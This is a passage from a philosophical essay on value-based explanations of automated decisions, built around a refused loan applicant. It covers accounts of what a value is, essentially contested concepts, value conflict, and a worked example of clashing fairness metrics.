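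But someone who wants to know whether the lender's rule is fair has to ask why loan history matters. The lender may use it as a sign of responsible borrowing or as a sign of wealth. That question is a request for reasons, and Taylor thinks putting it to an automated system is as misguided as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on your car. A right to such explanations would also subject companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor concludes that people should evaluate automated decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to act on without finding out why. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are also sceptical of a general right, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

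Taylor moves too quickly from the software to the lender. Taylor considers that a system might have reasons "by proxy", namely those of the company that uses it, but replies that companies usually keep these hidden as well. Hidden reasons can still be disclosed, however. Even if nobody can say why a neural network's weights came out as they did, someone at the lender can probably say why it collects loan histories, and a regulator could require them to. Taylor accepts that if a secretive company became more open, one could reasonably ask for its reasons.

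Outcomes are also a poor guide to a single case. Suppose one in a thousand of a lender's applicants has somebody else's default on their record. The lender's overall figures would look fine and wouldn't help those applicants discover the mistake. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy, and that a developed proposal would have to show this.

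### The people between the model and the decision

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) rejects the view, narrower than Taylor's, that a system needs no explanation if it is accurate enough. He argues that even people who care only about results should reject it, because somebody usually stands between the model's output and the final decision.

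In one experiment he cites, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system that was right 86% of the time were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake and relied too much on the system. In a study of 181 of them, those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and chose worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

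It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that the common kinds, such as feature importance scores and counterfactuals, make little or no difference to people's performance. He blames these methods rather than the idea of explaining, since they don't make people better at predicting what the system will do either. In a few studies, explanations that made the system's answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

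Taylor could accept all of this, because worse hiring is itself an outcome that anyone monitoring outcomes would notice. The experiments count against judging a system by its test accuracy, which is different from monitoring its outcomes. Buijsman has a better argument against relying on outcomes, which concerns challenges to single decisions. An applicant may accept every fact in their file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them. To argue this, they have to know how the lender reached that conclusion. Value-based forms of transparency would provide information about the goals and performance of the whole system, which lets people challenge the system but not the reasoning in their own case.

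Buijsman proposes making sure that someone can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the model. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without its help. A lender could similarly approve low-risk applicants automatically and leave the rest to loan officers who never see the score. Every refusal would then come from a person with motivating reasons that the applicant could ask about.

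This would be an improvement, though the officer would still know that the software had declined to approve the applicant. A refused applicant may also want to know why someone with a similar record got a loan. If the software approved that loan, no officer had a reason for it. Buijsman says approvals don't need contesting, but this seems wrong when the complaint is about unequal treatment.

### Values in design choices

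Even when no employee makes a decision, people designed the system that does, and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, proposes looking for reasons and values in that design. In her example, a hiring algorithm rejects Nora, a competent candidate. The usual methods explain the rejection by Nora's features, for instance by showing which features correlate with rejection, which caused it, or how Nora differs from a similar candidate who got the job. Kasirzadeh adds three kinds of explanation based on the designers' choices: how they represented candidates, what training data they used, and what mathematical objective they gave the algorithm. Each choice partly explains the rejection, because a different one could have led to a different result.

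Each also involves value judgements. Designers who describe candidates by age, education, gender and time in their last job have decided that these things matter. They have also left out whatever they couldn't measure, such as Nora's record of overcoming very difficult circumstances. If they train the algorithm to find people who are unlikely to quit, the employer's wish for staff who stay affects every score. That wish would also be the only reason April's likelihood of moving on counts against her.

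Kasirzadeh would give different stakeholders different explanations. Operators need to know the system's inputs and outputs, and decision subjects want to know which factors contributed to their result. Critics such as ethicists and social scientists need to know the design choices and the assumptions behind them. This division shouldn't be too strict, and Kasirzadeh says people can adapt it to the context. If gender is one of the features, Nora may care more about why anyone included it than about how much it contributed. The choice alone may not show the reason, just as a threshold of 0.5 doesn't show why a lender picked it.

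### Intended, embodied and realised values

In an account published in 2020, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a stricter test. He distinguishes the values designers intend from those a technology embodies and those its use realises. A technology embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its proper use serves the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety, but a badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, although its makers meant it to. People can kill with a bread knife, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

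Suppose a lender sets its threshold to protect people from debts they can't repay. If the people it refuses borrow elsewhere on worse terms, protection is an intended value but not an embodied one. Suppose instead that the refusals do keep people out of trouble, but the lender never touched the software's preset threshold. The system still doesn't embody protection, because the benefit is accidental. If the threshold is well designed to protect borrowers but branch staff override it to meet sales targets, the system embodies the value but fails to realise it.

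Van de Poel applies the test to whole systems, which for him include people and institutional rules as well as software. Not every part has to serve the value, so a lender could build in protection for borrowers by changing a rule and leaving the model alone. He warns that systems that keep learning after release can drift until they no longer serve a value their designers built in, so someone has to keep checking them.

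This account is useful for explanations because evidence, such as design records and what happens to people after a refusal, can refute a claim like "our system is built to protect borrowers". The account works less well when a system does harm that nobody intended. If a lending system regularly disadvantages single parents by accident, then on this account it doesn't embody that disvalue. Van de Poel would say that it fails to embody the opposite, positive value, and that designers who learn of such harm have to redesign the system. That is a reasonable view about design, but a lender that listed only its system's embodied values would report mostly good things.

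### Where to look for the values behind a refusal

An applicant who reads that a loan refusal reflects certain values can reasonably ask whose values they are. They are least likely to be the model's own, at least if it is a simple predictor of default. Its designers' values affect what it predicts and which facts about people it uses. But if the lender bought the model from a supplier, the person who writes the refusal letter may not know why the supplier made those choices.

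The lender decides what the score is for, and its staff have motivating reasons that they can answer questions about. But the institution may not have a single reason. A credit committee might agree on a threshold of 0.5 because one member wants to protect the lender's capital and another wants to protect borrowers, in which case no single value led to the threshold.

Although the lender's rules have no motives, they are still the best place to look for a value that bears on every refusal, because outsiders can inspect them and check their effects. These rules include the lender's threshold, its exceptions and its policy on who may override the software. The lender has to answer for having adopted them.

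The values in these places can differ. A supplier may have built the model only to be accurate, and the committee may have cared only about capital, yet the rule may still protect borrowers. The statement "Our system values responsible lending" would then be false of the model, the supplier and the committee. At most, it would loosely describe what the rule does.

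## Rival definitions of a value

Suppose a lender was thinking only of its capital when it set a limit on loans, but the limit also keeps people out of debts they can't repay. Protection from debt isn't "the value behind" a refusal if values are motives, but it might be if a value is something good, whether or not anyone had it in mind.

People who study values disagree about what a value is. The Encyclopedia of World Problems lists a series of definitions. For the sociologist George Lundberg, something is a value when people act to keep it or get more of it. For Stuart Dodd, also a sociologist, a value is in practice whatever people say they want. If someone says they want savings but spends every penny, savings are a value by Dodd's definition and not by Lundberg's.

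### Values and their neighbours

Some of the confusion comes from related terms. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) defines several of them separately. The scoresheet is a form for recording what sort of explanations a system can give, including which concepts they use. The paper defines values as "universal high-level drivers of human behaviour", such as seeking power over others. A valuing is more specific. It shows someone's positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome, such as enjoying snow.

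The first four rows below follow their definitions, and the other three give the ordinary senses of words they don't define.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A general driver of behaviour | Protecting people from debts they can't repay |
| Valuing | A feeling for or against a particular action or outcome | "I'd hate to see this applicant default again" |
| Preference | A ranking of some options above others | Would sooner refuse a good borrower than accept a bad one |
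| Goal | Something an agent is working towards | Halving defaults by next year |
| Norm | A rule about what must, may or must not happen | Refuse anyone with a risk above 0.5 |
| Principle | General guidance that still needs judgement | Don't lend people more than they can afford |
| Right | A claim that others have a duty to respect | An applicant's claim to have errors in their file corrected |

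The same concern can appear in several rows. Privacy, for example, can be a value, a right and the subject of a norm. But the category affects what a lender commits itself to. A lender can reach the goal of halving defaults, but protecting people from debt is a value, and that work is never finished. The lender can obey a norm without sharing the value the norm serves, perhaps because it fears a fine. And if an applicant has a right to correct their file, the lender can't refuse on the ground that corrections are expensive.

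Of the rival definitions, valuings commit a lender to the least. A loan officer who says she would hate to see this applicant default again has said nothing about anyone else. A lender that claims to value protecting people from debt should also stop, for example, sending credit offers to customers who are behind on their payments. Winikoff and colleagues point out that people explain their behaviour with beliefs, goals and valuings, and that software is easier to understand if its explanations use the same concepts. But their form has a box for values and none for valuings. Someone filling it in for a system that reports valuings would have to tick "Other", or tick "Values" and make the system's explanations sound more principled than they are.

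### Values as what people hold desirable

The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn gave an influential definition in 1951, describing a value as a "conception, explicit or implicit", of the desirable (Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). This conception belongs to an individual or a group and influences which ends they choose and how they pursue them.

"Desirable" here means what people think it right to want, not just what they want. Someone who likes spinach better than broccoli has a preference. If they defend spinach by its vitamins, Kluckhohn says, the preference becomes one of their values. The distinction is needed because people often blame themselves for what they want, and a definition based on wants alone would miss that conflict. A branch manager, for example, might want the bonus that comes with every loan sold and still think it wrong to sell loans to people who can't repay.

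Kluckhohn (1958), in *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, held that researchers can describe values as objectively as other facts about a culture. They observe what people say and do, and what they leave unsaid or undone. For a lender, the evidence might include what its managers praise and which profitable loans they turn down.

Kluckhohn's definition is weakest on implicit values. People may never have put such a value into words, so an observer has to do it for them. Kluckhohn's safeguard is that they can then agree or disagree. This works when they have nothing to gain by their answer, but a lender asked whether protecting borrowers was its unspoken value has a strong incentive to say yes.

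In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, such as honesty, or one state of life, such as security for one's family, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach thought that people have fairly few values and mostly share the same ones, but rank them differently. He therefore asked people to rank 18 values of each type.

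A ranking of values makes people easy to compare, but it contains too little information to explain a threshold. Suppose two lenders both rank protection from debt above access to credit, and so regard a default as worse than a wrongful refusal. The first considers a default only slightly worse, so it should refuse applicants whose risk of default is above a limit just under 0.5. The second considers a default 19 times as bad, so its limit should be 0.05. An applicant with a risk of 0.3 would get a loan from the first lender but not from the second, even though both rank the values the same way.

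### Schwartz's circle

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals" that vary in importance and guide people's lives. Because values are trans-situational, they differ from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Schwartz derives ten basic values from people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and their groups' need to survive. Conformity is one of the ten because groups fall apart if people don't restrain impulses that hurt others.

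Acting on one value can help or hinder another. Pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping people, but it fits well with pursuing status. Schwartz therefore arranges the values in a circle, with similarly motivated values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one knows), and universalism (care for everyone and for nature), which is next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition are so close that they share a segment. One axis runs between serving oneself and serving others, and the other between openness to change and "conservation", meaning order and restraint.

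The circle implies that if an attitude has its highest correlation with one value and its lowest with another, its correlations with the remaining values should fall steadily around the circle from the first to the second. Schwartz gives the example of a survey of more than 35,000 Europeans, in which people who valued conformity and tradition tended to oppose gay people being free to live as they wish, while those who valued universalism and hedonism tended to support it. Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure, and when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, no further basic value emerged. This is strong evidence about how people's ratings of values correlate, but weaker evidence about what motivates their actions.

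The circle describes the quarrel over the refused loan rather well. An applicant who says the risk was theirs to take appeals to self-direction, and a lender that wants to keep them out of trouble appeals to security. These values are on opposite sides of the circle, and Schwartz (2022) says people everywhere experience conflict between openness and conservation.

The theory is less good at identifying the value behind the refusal. "Security" could cover a lender's worry about its own capital as well as its worry about the applicant. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider the theory a good starting point for building values into software but say that its values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. Power is also one of the ten values, so a value needn't be admirable. "We refused you to keep control of our money" could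 be an accurate value-based explanation without justifying the refusal.

### Asking the people a system affects

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning present a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. They define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which can be friendship, clean air or morning tea. They argue that facts about the world can't by themselves settle what matters, because that also depends on people's interests and desires within a culture. So designers have to study people, including those who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a refused loan applicant who has never seen the lender's software.

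The method involves more than a poll. When Friedman and colleagues studied how web browsers handled cookies, the small files that websites store on users' computers, they began with an analysis of informed consent, taken partly from research ethics. It held that people should get the relevant information, understand it, be competent to decide, decide freely, and have a clear chance to refuse. The browsers of 1999 did badly by this standard because they still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings. After testing a redesigned browser, the team added the requirement that asking for consent mustn't distract people so much that they start clicking without thinking.

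The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that asking people for their values confuses what they want with what they ought to want. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports Manders-Huits's view that designers then can't tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". Suppose a lender's existing customers say they care about low interest rates and don't mind whom the lender turns away to keep rates low. Low rates then count as a value, and the definition offers no reason to object.

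Asking people what they value also introduces a bias, as Schwartz's findings show. People tend to give less importance to most values that they have little chance of realising, although material well-being and security matter more to people who lack them. Applicants who have never had much say over their own lives might therefore tell a researcher that having a say isn't very important to them.

Advocates of the method have narrowed the definition. A later version, quoted in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018), adds "with a focus on ethics and morality". This excludes non-moral preferences such as morning tea, but values still depend on what people find important. The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* describes a bolder position, that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. That would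 answer Manders-Huits, but it doesn't follow from the definition, and someone has to decide which values have this standing. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) cites a criticism that the method leans towards western, liberal values. Borning, one of the method's developers, co-wrote that criticism.

A lender can at least avoid presenting one group's values as another's. According to *About VSD*, proponents of value sensitive design distinguish the designers' values, the values that a technology explicitly supports, and the stakeholders' values.

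### Values in practice and values on trial

Other critics doubt that values are inner preferences that one can discover by asking. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* makes this objection and examines what designers are doing when they answer interview questions about values. For instance, a designer who talks about fairness may be trying to make a good impression, and what they say may have little to do with how they design. *Visions, Values, and Videos* (2020) treats values as part of the accounts that people give of their everyday practice. On this approach, one might learn a lender's values by watching how its staff handle borderline applications and listening to how they explain what they did.

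Looking for values in practice would expose a value that exists only on the lender's website. But it works less well when the practice itself is at fault. If staff approve their friends' applications without scrutiny, their practice expresses loyalty, and it is hard to say that they are falling short of the lender's values unless those values exist somewhere other than in the practice. There is also little practice to observe when an application is refused without any employee's involvement.

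JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015), in *Values as hypotheses*, draw on the philosopher John Dewey to argue that values remain hypothetical until action confirms them. A lender might start from the idea that caution serves people who are short of money, set a limit of 0.5, and find out what happens to the people it refuses. If many lose their jobs because they couldn't buy a car, the lender has to rethink what caution is good for. This view is appealing because people often don't know what a value requires of them until they try to act on it. In the browser project, for example, Friedman and colleagues learned from testing that too many requests for consent can defeat consent.

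But an experiment needs a standard of success. Suppose a refused applicant stays out of debt and also stays unemployed. The lender might think this confirms the value of caution, and the applicant might think this refutes it. They would need some other view about what makes a life go better to settle the disagreement, and that view is also a value. The applicant also wants an answer before the results are in.

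### What is worth caring about

Many philosophers use "value" to mean what is really worth caring about. On this use, "freedom from crushing debt is a value" is a claim about such freedom, not about anyone's opinion of it. People sometimes think they were wrong about values, and this definition makes sense of that. Someone who loses their home and concludes that they had cared too little about security thinks they made a mistake, not just that their tastes changed.

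The difficulty for explanations is that freedom from debt can be a normative reason for the lender's limit without having been anyone's motivating reason.

Other philosophers start with the attitude of valuing. Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" holds that a person who values something believes that it is valuable, is prone to certain emotions about it, regards those emotions as appropriate, and treats some facts about it as reasons to act. This explains how someone can believe that chess is valuable without valuing it themselves. People can also value things that are worthless or cruel. The account casts doubt on a loan officer's claim to value borrowers' welfare if the officer feels nothing on hearing that one of them has lost their home. It fits people better than institutions, which have no emotions except those of their staff.

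Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains both valuing something and being valuable in terms of reasons. To value something is to believe one has reasons to respond to it favourably, for instance by admiring or protecting it. To be valuable is to have other properties that do give people such reasons, and being valuable isn't a further reason. Scanlon's example is a holiday resort. Its pleasantness is a reason to go there, and the fact that it is also good isn't a second reason. Philosophers call this the "buck-passing" account because it passes the job of supplying reasons from goodness to other properties.

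A lender who writes "Our limit reflects the value of responsible lending" in a refusal letter hasn't yet given the applicant a reason to accept the limit. The lender also has to explain what makes the limit worth having, perhaps that most people who borrowed at this level of risk fell behind and had to sell what they had bought. The applicant can check a claim like that, or argue that it doesn't apply to them.

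Scanlon also holds that the right response to a value isn't always to produce more of it. Someone who values friendship doesn't betray a friend to make two new ones. Similarly, a lender that values honesty towards applicants has a reason to tell an applicant the truth, even if deceiving that applicant would lead to more honest letters overall.

The best-known objection to Scanlon's account involves a demon who will torture anyone who doesn't admire a saucer of mud. The threat gives people an excellent reason to admire the mud, but it doesn't make the mud valuable. Similarly, a bank employee whose bonus depends on enthusiasm for the bank's rules has a reason to favour the rules that doesn't make them valuable. Scanlon's defenders have to separate reasons that bear on a thing's worth from reasons that merely make it useful to favour the thing, and they haven't agreed on how to do it.

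### Preferences and numbers

Economists mostly don't use values in any of these senses. For them, as *Values Theory and Research* puts it, "objects have value but people have preferences". One tradition, which began with Paul Samuelson in the 1930s, infers preferences from choices because observers can see choices but not motives. An economist would infer from a lender's limit of 0.5 only how bad the lender considers a default compared with a wrongful refusal, and wouldn't need to know whose interests the lender had in mind.

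That simplicity is also the approach's weakness. A gambler who repeatedly takes out expensive loans, and wishes they could stop, reveals a preference for borrowing. Kluckhohn would say that the gambler desires the loans without thinking them desirable. A lender that relied only on these choices could claim to be giving the gambler what they value.

Computer scientists often represent values as numbers so that software can use them. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, give each agent a value profile, which assigns a weight to each value. The agent also scores propositions about the world against each value. A proposition is acceptable to the agent only if its score for every value is at least as high as that value's weight. In their example, someone who cares little about taste will drink any coffee, while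 someone who cares a lot will send bad coffee back.

For the refused loan, the numbers might be as follows.

| | Protection from debt | Access to credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's weights | 2 | 1 |
| Score for "the applicant gets the loan" | 1 | 3 |
| Score for "the applicant is refused" | 3 | 1 |

Lending fails because it scores 1 for protection and the lender requires 2. Refusing meets both requirements. If the lender raised the access weight to 2, neither outcome would be acceptable.

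A weight in this system is a minimum standard, so a very good score for access can't make up for a poor one for protection. Many other systems multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. With the weights in the table, lending would get (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 5 and refusing (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 7, so the lender would still refuse. But if the weight for access rose to 3, lending would score higher, 11 to 9. Without the formula, an applicant learns very little from being told that protection has "a weight of 2". Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is strict and say they have developed more lenient ones. They also let a score be indeterminate, in which case the proposition passes. For example, if nobody has considered how a loan would affect the applicant's privacy, privacy can't count against the loan.

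An advantage of explicit weights is that anyone with access to the software can change them and see whether the decision changes. But Tzeng and Dignum argue against treating values as static preferences or fixed utilities. They describe an employee who values honesty but, on a manager's instructions, temporarily keeps information from a client during negotiations. Software that inferred the employee's weights from this period would assign honesty a low weight, even though people often compromise for a while and later return to their values.

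Some computer scientists define values without using numbers. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition from the philosophy of science, on which an entity's values are the properties that are desirable for that kind of entity. Contestability can then be a value of a lending system, as sharpness is of a knife, whether or not the software has desires. The paper arranges these values in a circle inspired by Schwartz's to show which ones are in tension. The definition leaves open for whom a property is desirable, and accurate predictions of default, for example, are useful to a loan shark as well as to a careful lender.

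### The same refusal under each definition

Suppose the lender's credit committee chose the limit of 0.5 because it thought protecting the lender's capital was right. Suppose also that applicants told the lender's researchers they care most about making their own decisions, and that records show the limit keeps many people out of debts they couldn't repay. The value behind the refusal could then be any of the following.

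| What a value is | "The value behind this decision" | Who could say so | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conception of the desirable | Guarding the lender's capital | The committee, or someone who studied its conduct | Minutes showing that nobody discussed the limit |
| An enduring belief about what is preferable | The belief that prudence is better than daring | Members who have ranked their values | Members who drop the belief within weeks |
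| A guiding goal on Schwartz's circle | Security, or perhaps power | A psychologist who surveyed the members | Low ratings for both |
| What people consider important | Capital, for the committee; independence, for applicants, which counts against refusing | Each group for itself | Better interviews that give different answers |
| Part of everyday practice | Caution, if staff defend the limit in their daily work | Someone who watches them | Staff who waive the limit when it is awkward |
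| A hypothesis | Caution, still on trial | Whoever follows up the results | Refusals that leave people worse off |
| What is really worth caring about | Freedom from unpayable debt, though nobody had it in mind | Anyone with a good argument | A better argument that the choice belonged to the applicant |
| Having properties that give reasons | The limit's tendency to keep people out of such debt | Anyone with the records and an argument | Records showing that refused applicants fare no better |
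| An attitude of valuing | The members' attachment to the lender's capital | The members | Indifference when the lender loses money |
| A preference | Treating a default as no worse than a wrongful refusal | An analyst with the lender's past decisions | Accepting a risk of 0.7 and refusing one of 0.6 on the same terms |
| A numerical weight | None, because the software stores a limit and no weights for values | A developer | Finding such weights in the code |

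Every row describes the same lender, limit and applicant, but letters based on different rows would tell the applicant quite different things. The lender could therefore choose the row that makes it look best, such as freedom from unpayable debt, even though the committee never considered that. The lender can avoid misleading applicants by dropping the word "value" and writing "we chose this limit in order to", "our applicants told us that", or "our records show that the limit does", whichever it means.

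### Whether everyone can be wrong about a value

Some of these statements would be false only if a value can be real or unreal regardless of what people think. Philosophers disagree about this, and Kluckhohn's 1958 paper lists four positions: that values are eternal objects, that they are relative to people's opinions, that value judgements express emotions and are neither true nor false, and that values can be studied by the same methods as anything else in nature.

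Who is right about what values are makes no difference to most of the table. Whether the committee was thinking of its capital is a question about the committee. A philosopher who thinks "debt is bad" only expresses a feeling can still agree that the lender lied about having that feeling.

Which definition of a value is right matters when a lender claims that what it favours really is valuable. A bank in the 1950s might have refused to lend to married women without their husbands' consent, and given family harmony as its reason. Everyone at the time, including the women it refused, might have agreed that harmony mattered more than a wife's independence. If values are relative to a society's opinions, the bank would have been right about the value, and a critic within that society could have disputed only whether the rule promoted harmony. If values don't depend on opinion, everyone would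 have been wrong. If value judgements only express feelings, nobody would have been right or wrong about the value, though a critic could still have tried to change how people felt.

David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) proposes an intermediate view. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, and a value is whatever we would be disposed to value once we had imagined it as fully as possible. On this view, values depend on us, but everyone can still be wrong about them, perhaps because nobody had properly imagined being a wife who couldn't borrow money.

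On any of these views, therefore, the statements "we set this limit to keep people out of debt" and "this limit keeps people out of debt" can be false. The dispute is over the statement "keeping people out of debt is worth refusing some who would have repaid". Records of past applicants' outcomes are relevant to that statement but can't prove it, and a survey could prove it only if values are a matter of opinion.

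## Why the definition stays disputed and how context changes what a value requires

A lender and a refused applicant could agree on what sort of thing a value is and still disagree about which values matter in lending. For example, only the lender might count protection from debt. Even if both count fairness, they could disagree about what it requires of a lending system.

People often confuse these disputes, although progress on one may not help resolve another. Deciding that values are motives doesn't show whether protection from debt matters, and agreeing that fairness matters doesn't show whom a fair lender would refuse. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, distinguishes conflicts between readings of one value from conflicts between values. Non-discrimination, for example, might rule out only hostility or neglect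 towards a group, or it might also rule out neutral-looking criteria that put the group at a disadvantage. A more exact definition helps in that case, but not when a court's most accurate software for predicting reoffending is also secret. The court has to give up some accuracy or some transparency, however carefully it defines them. Nor does a more exact definition help when software meets every value in a set of guidelines that never mentions victims, but leads to the release of people who commit more crimes.

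### Gallie's bowlers

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some concepts produce endless disputes even when the people in them are neither confused nor stubborn. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) illustrates this with an invented sport a bit like skittles. It has no points, judges or seasons, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team specialises in speed and another in direction. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over the other teams' supporters. Nobody has a general rule for deciding whether superb fast bowling beats superb straight bowling.

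Gallie gives seven conditions. The table sets each beside the bowling and beside arguments about fair lending, which are not Gallie's example.

| Condition | Bowling | Fair lending |
|---|---|---|
| The concept credits someone with a valued achievement | Being "the champions" | Calling a lender fair praises it |
| The achievement is complex, but people value it as a whole | Speed, direction, height, swerve and spin | Accuracy, equal treatment, attention to circumstances |
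| People can rank its parts differently without absurdity | Speed first, or direction first | Accuracy first, or equal treatment first |
| It can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways | New grounds, different light | New kinds of data about applicants |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Rival supporters argue | Lenders and critics answer each other |
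| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | An admired early team | Perhaps some agreed cases of unfairness |
| Competition between uses plausibly helps the achievement develop | Teams push each other to improve | Perhaps, if critics make lenders look for mistakes |

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie adds the last two to answer the objection that the teams may not be playing the same game. If one side wants to be best at fast bowling and the other at straight bowling, they are using one word for two aims and can stop arguing once they notice. Gallie replies that the teams share a game if they are all trying to carry on the same admired team's way of playing, and that arguing over the title is worthwhile if it improves everybody's bowling.

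This defence is weaker than it looks, and Gallie calls it "conditional in the extreme". Even art, one of Gallie's real examples, has no single tradition that everyone looks back to. As far as I know, fair lending has no admired early lender either, only practices that nearly everyone now condemns, such as refusing people loans because of their race. So we have to work out case by case whether "fair" is contested or just ambiguous.

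Overuse of Gallie's label "essentially contested" doesn't help. Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, found law review articles that applied it to over forty concepts, including bankruptcy and motherhood, often to mean only that people argue about them a lot. Waldron takes "essentially" to mean that people disagree about a concept's central cases as well as borderline ones, such as whether a bluish green is blue. Democracy fits this description because some people regard the United States as a model democracy, while others think it lacks something essential, such as real power for its poorest citizens.

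Gallie says that these disputes are "not resolvable by argument of any kind", but individuals can still change sides for good reasons. A wavering supporter of one team might see a rival play brilliantly, realise what they had admired in their original team all along, and switch. The same match might only impress a more committed supporter, who could still see why the waverer switched. The philosopher John Gray questioned the point of a contest that nobody can win. Waldron answers that people can sensibly hope to improve both the argument and everyone's understanding of the ideal.

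Väyrynen's *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* gives a good reason to doubt that the conditions show nobody can win. Suppose one ailment causes short bursts of intense pain, and another causes slightly milder pain that never stops. Which is more painful depends on how much weight one gives to intensity and how much to duration. The word "painful" has several dimensions, people can weigh them differently, and new cases can change the weights, so it has the structure that Gallie describes even though, for Väyrynen, it isn't an evaluative word. Yet people often settle such questions. Staff at a hospital that is running short of painkillers might agree to count duration heavily because chronic pain does more damage to patients' lives. Having many dimensions therefore explains why people can disagree about fairness, but not why they would have to keep disagreeing forever.

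### One concept, several conceptions

John Rawls gave another popular account, which distinguishes the concept of justice from conceptions of it. Under the concept, institutions are just when they don't make arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. People with rival conceptions are therefore disagreeing about the same thing.

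Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a parent who tells their children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has particular cases in mind, but means the instruction to cover more than those. If a child later convinces the parent that one of those cases was actually fair, the parent changes their mind about what fairness requires without changing the instruction.

This distinction is compatible with settling the dispute. One conception may be the best, and Rawls wrote a book arguing that his was.

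Its weak point is the shared core. In *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, Brun observes that people may agree only on a broader category. Two people who agree that they are discussing flowers can still talk past each other if one means roses and the other means violets. Sometimes people don't even agree on a core. Philosophers disagree about whether freedom is simply something a person has, or always freedom from some obstacle to do some particular thing. People who work out a theory may also find that their starting definition was inconsistent or too vague, and revise it.

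Brun thinks people can have a real argument about a concept if they share a starting point. They can argue about democracy, for example, if they agree that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea isn't, even if they couldn't agree on a definition. This suits fairness better than Gallie's exemplar does, because a lender and its critics can argue about fairness without a shared exemplar, as long as there are some cases they would all call unfair.

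### When good things conflict

People who agree on what every value means may still have to choose between values. Isaiah Berlin held that there are many genuine values, that they can't all be fully realised together, and that they don't all reduce to one. This view, value pluralism, rules out a perfect society in which nobody has to give up anything important, but it still allows for a right answer in a particular case. Berlin thought that people could balance claims and reach sensible compromises, since in a concrete situation some claims are stronger than others.

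Incommensurability is a more serious obstacle. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. There is a well-known argument that such options exist, though this sounds impossible.

1. A lender is choosing between two systems. One is more accurate but secret. The other makes more mistakes, but applicants can see how it works. After careful thought, the lender judges that neither is better.
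2. The supplier of the secret system improves it so that it wrongly refuses one person fewer in every 10,000.
3. If the two systems had been exactly equal, this small improvement would make the secret one better.
4. The lender still doesn't think the secret one is better.
5. So the systems weren't equal.

Raz would conclude that the lender may rationally choose either system. Ruth Chang accepts that one option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other, but says they can still be compared. She calls such options "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, and says that people facing such a choice can create a reason for one option by committing themselves to it. On either view, the lender can make a reasonable choice but won't discover through more argument that one system was better all along.

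The fourth step is the doubtful one. One system may be better without the lender being able to tell, and then a small improvement wouldn't remove the doubt. Or "better" may be vague here. So a hard choice is weak evidence that two values are incommensurable, since it may only mean that nobody has settled the matter yet.

Petersen considers avoiding such deadlocks by ranking the values, or by holding that only one thing, such as well-being, matters in itself. He grants that both approaches do better in theory than accepting that some conflicts have no resolution, but he defends acceptance for real decisions. Well-being is hard to use as the single measure because the lender would have to work out how much secrecy harms everyone it affects, and compare that with the harm of a few more wrongful refusals. But accepting that a conflict has no resolution doesn't tell people what to do when they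 have to decide soon.

### One system, fair and unfair

Different standards of fairness can conflict, and arithmetic can show exactly how. Suppose a lender's applicants belong to two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 would default if they got a loan, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the system refuses 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

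| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters refused | 40 | 16 |
| Good payers refused | 10 | 4 |
| All refusals | 50 | 20 |
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good payers refused | 20% | 5% |

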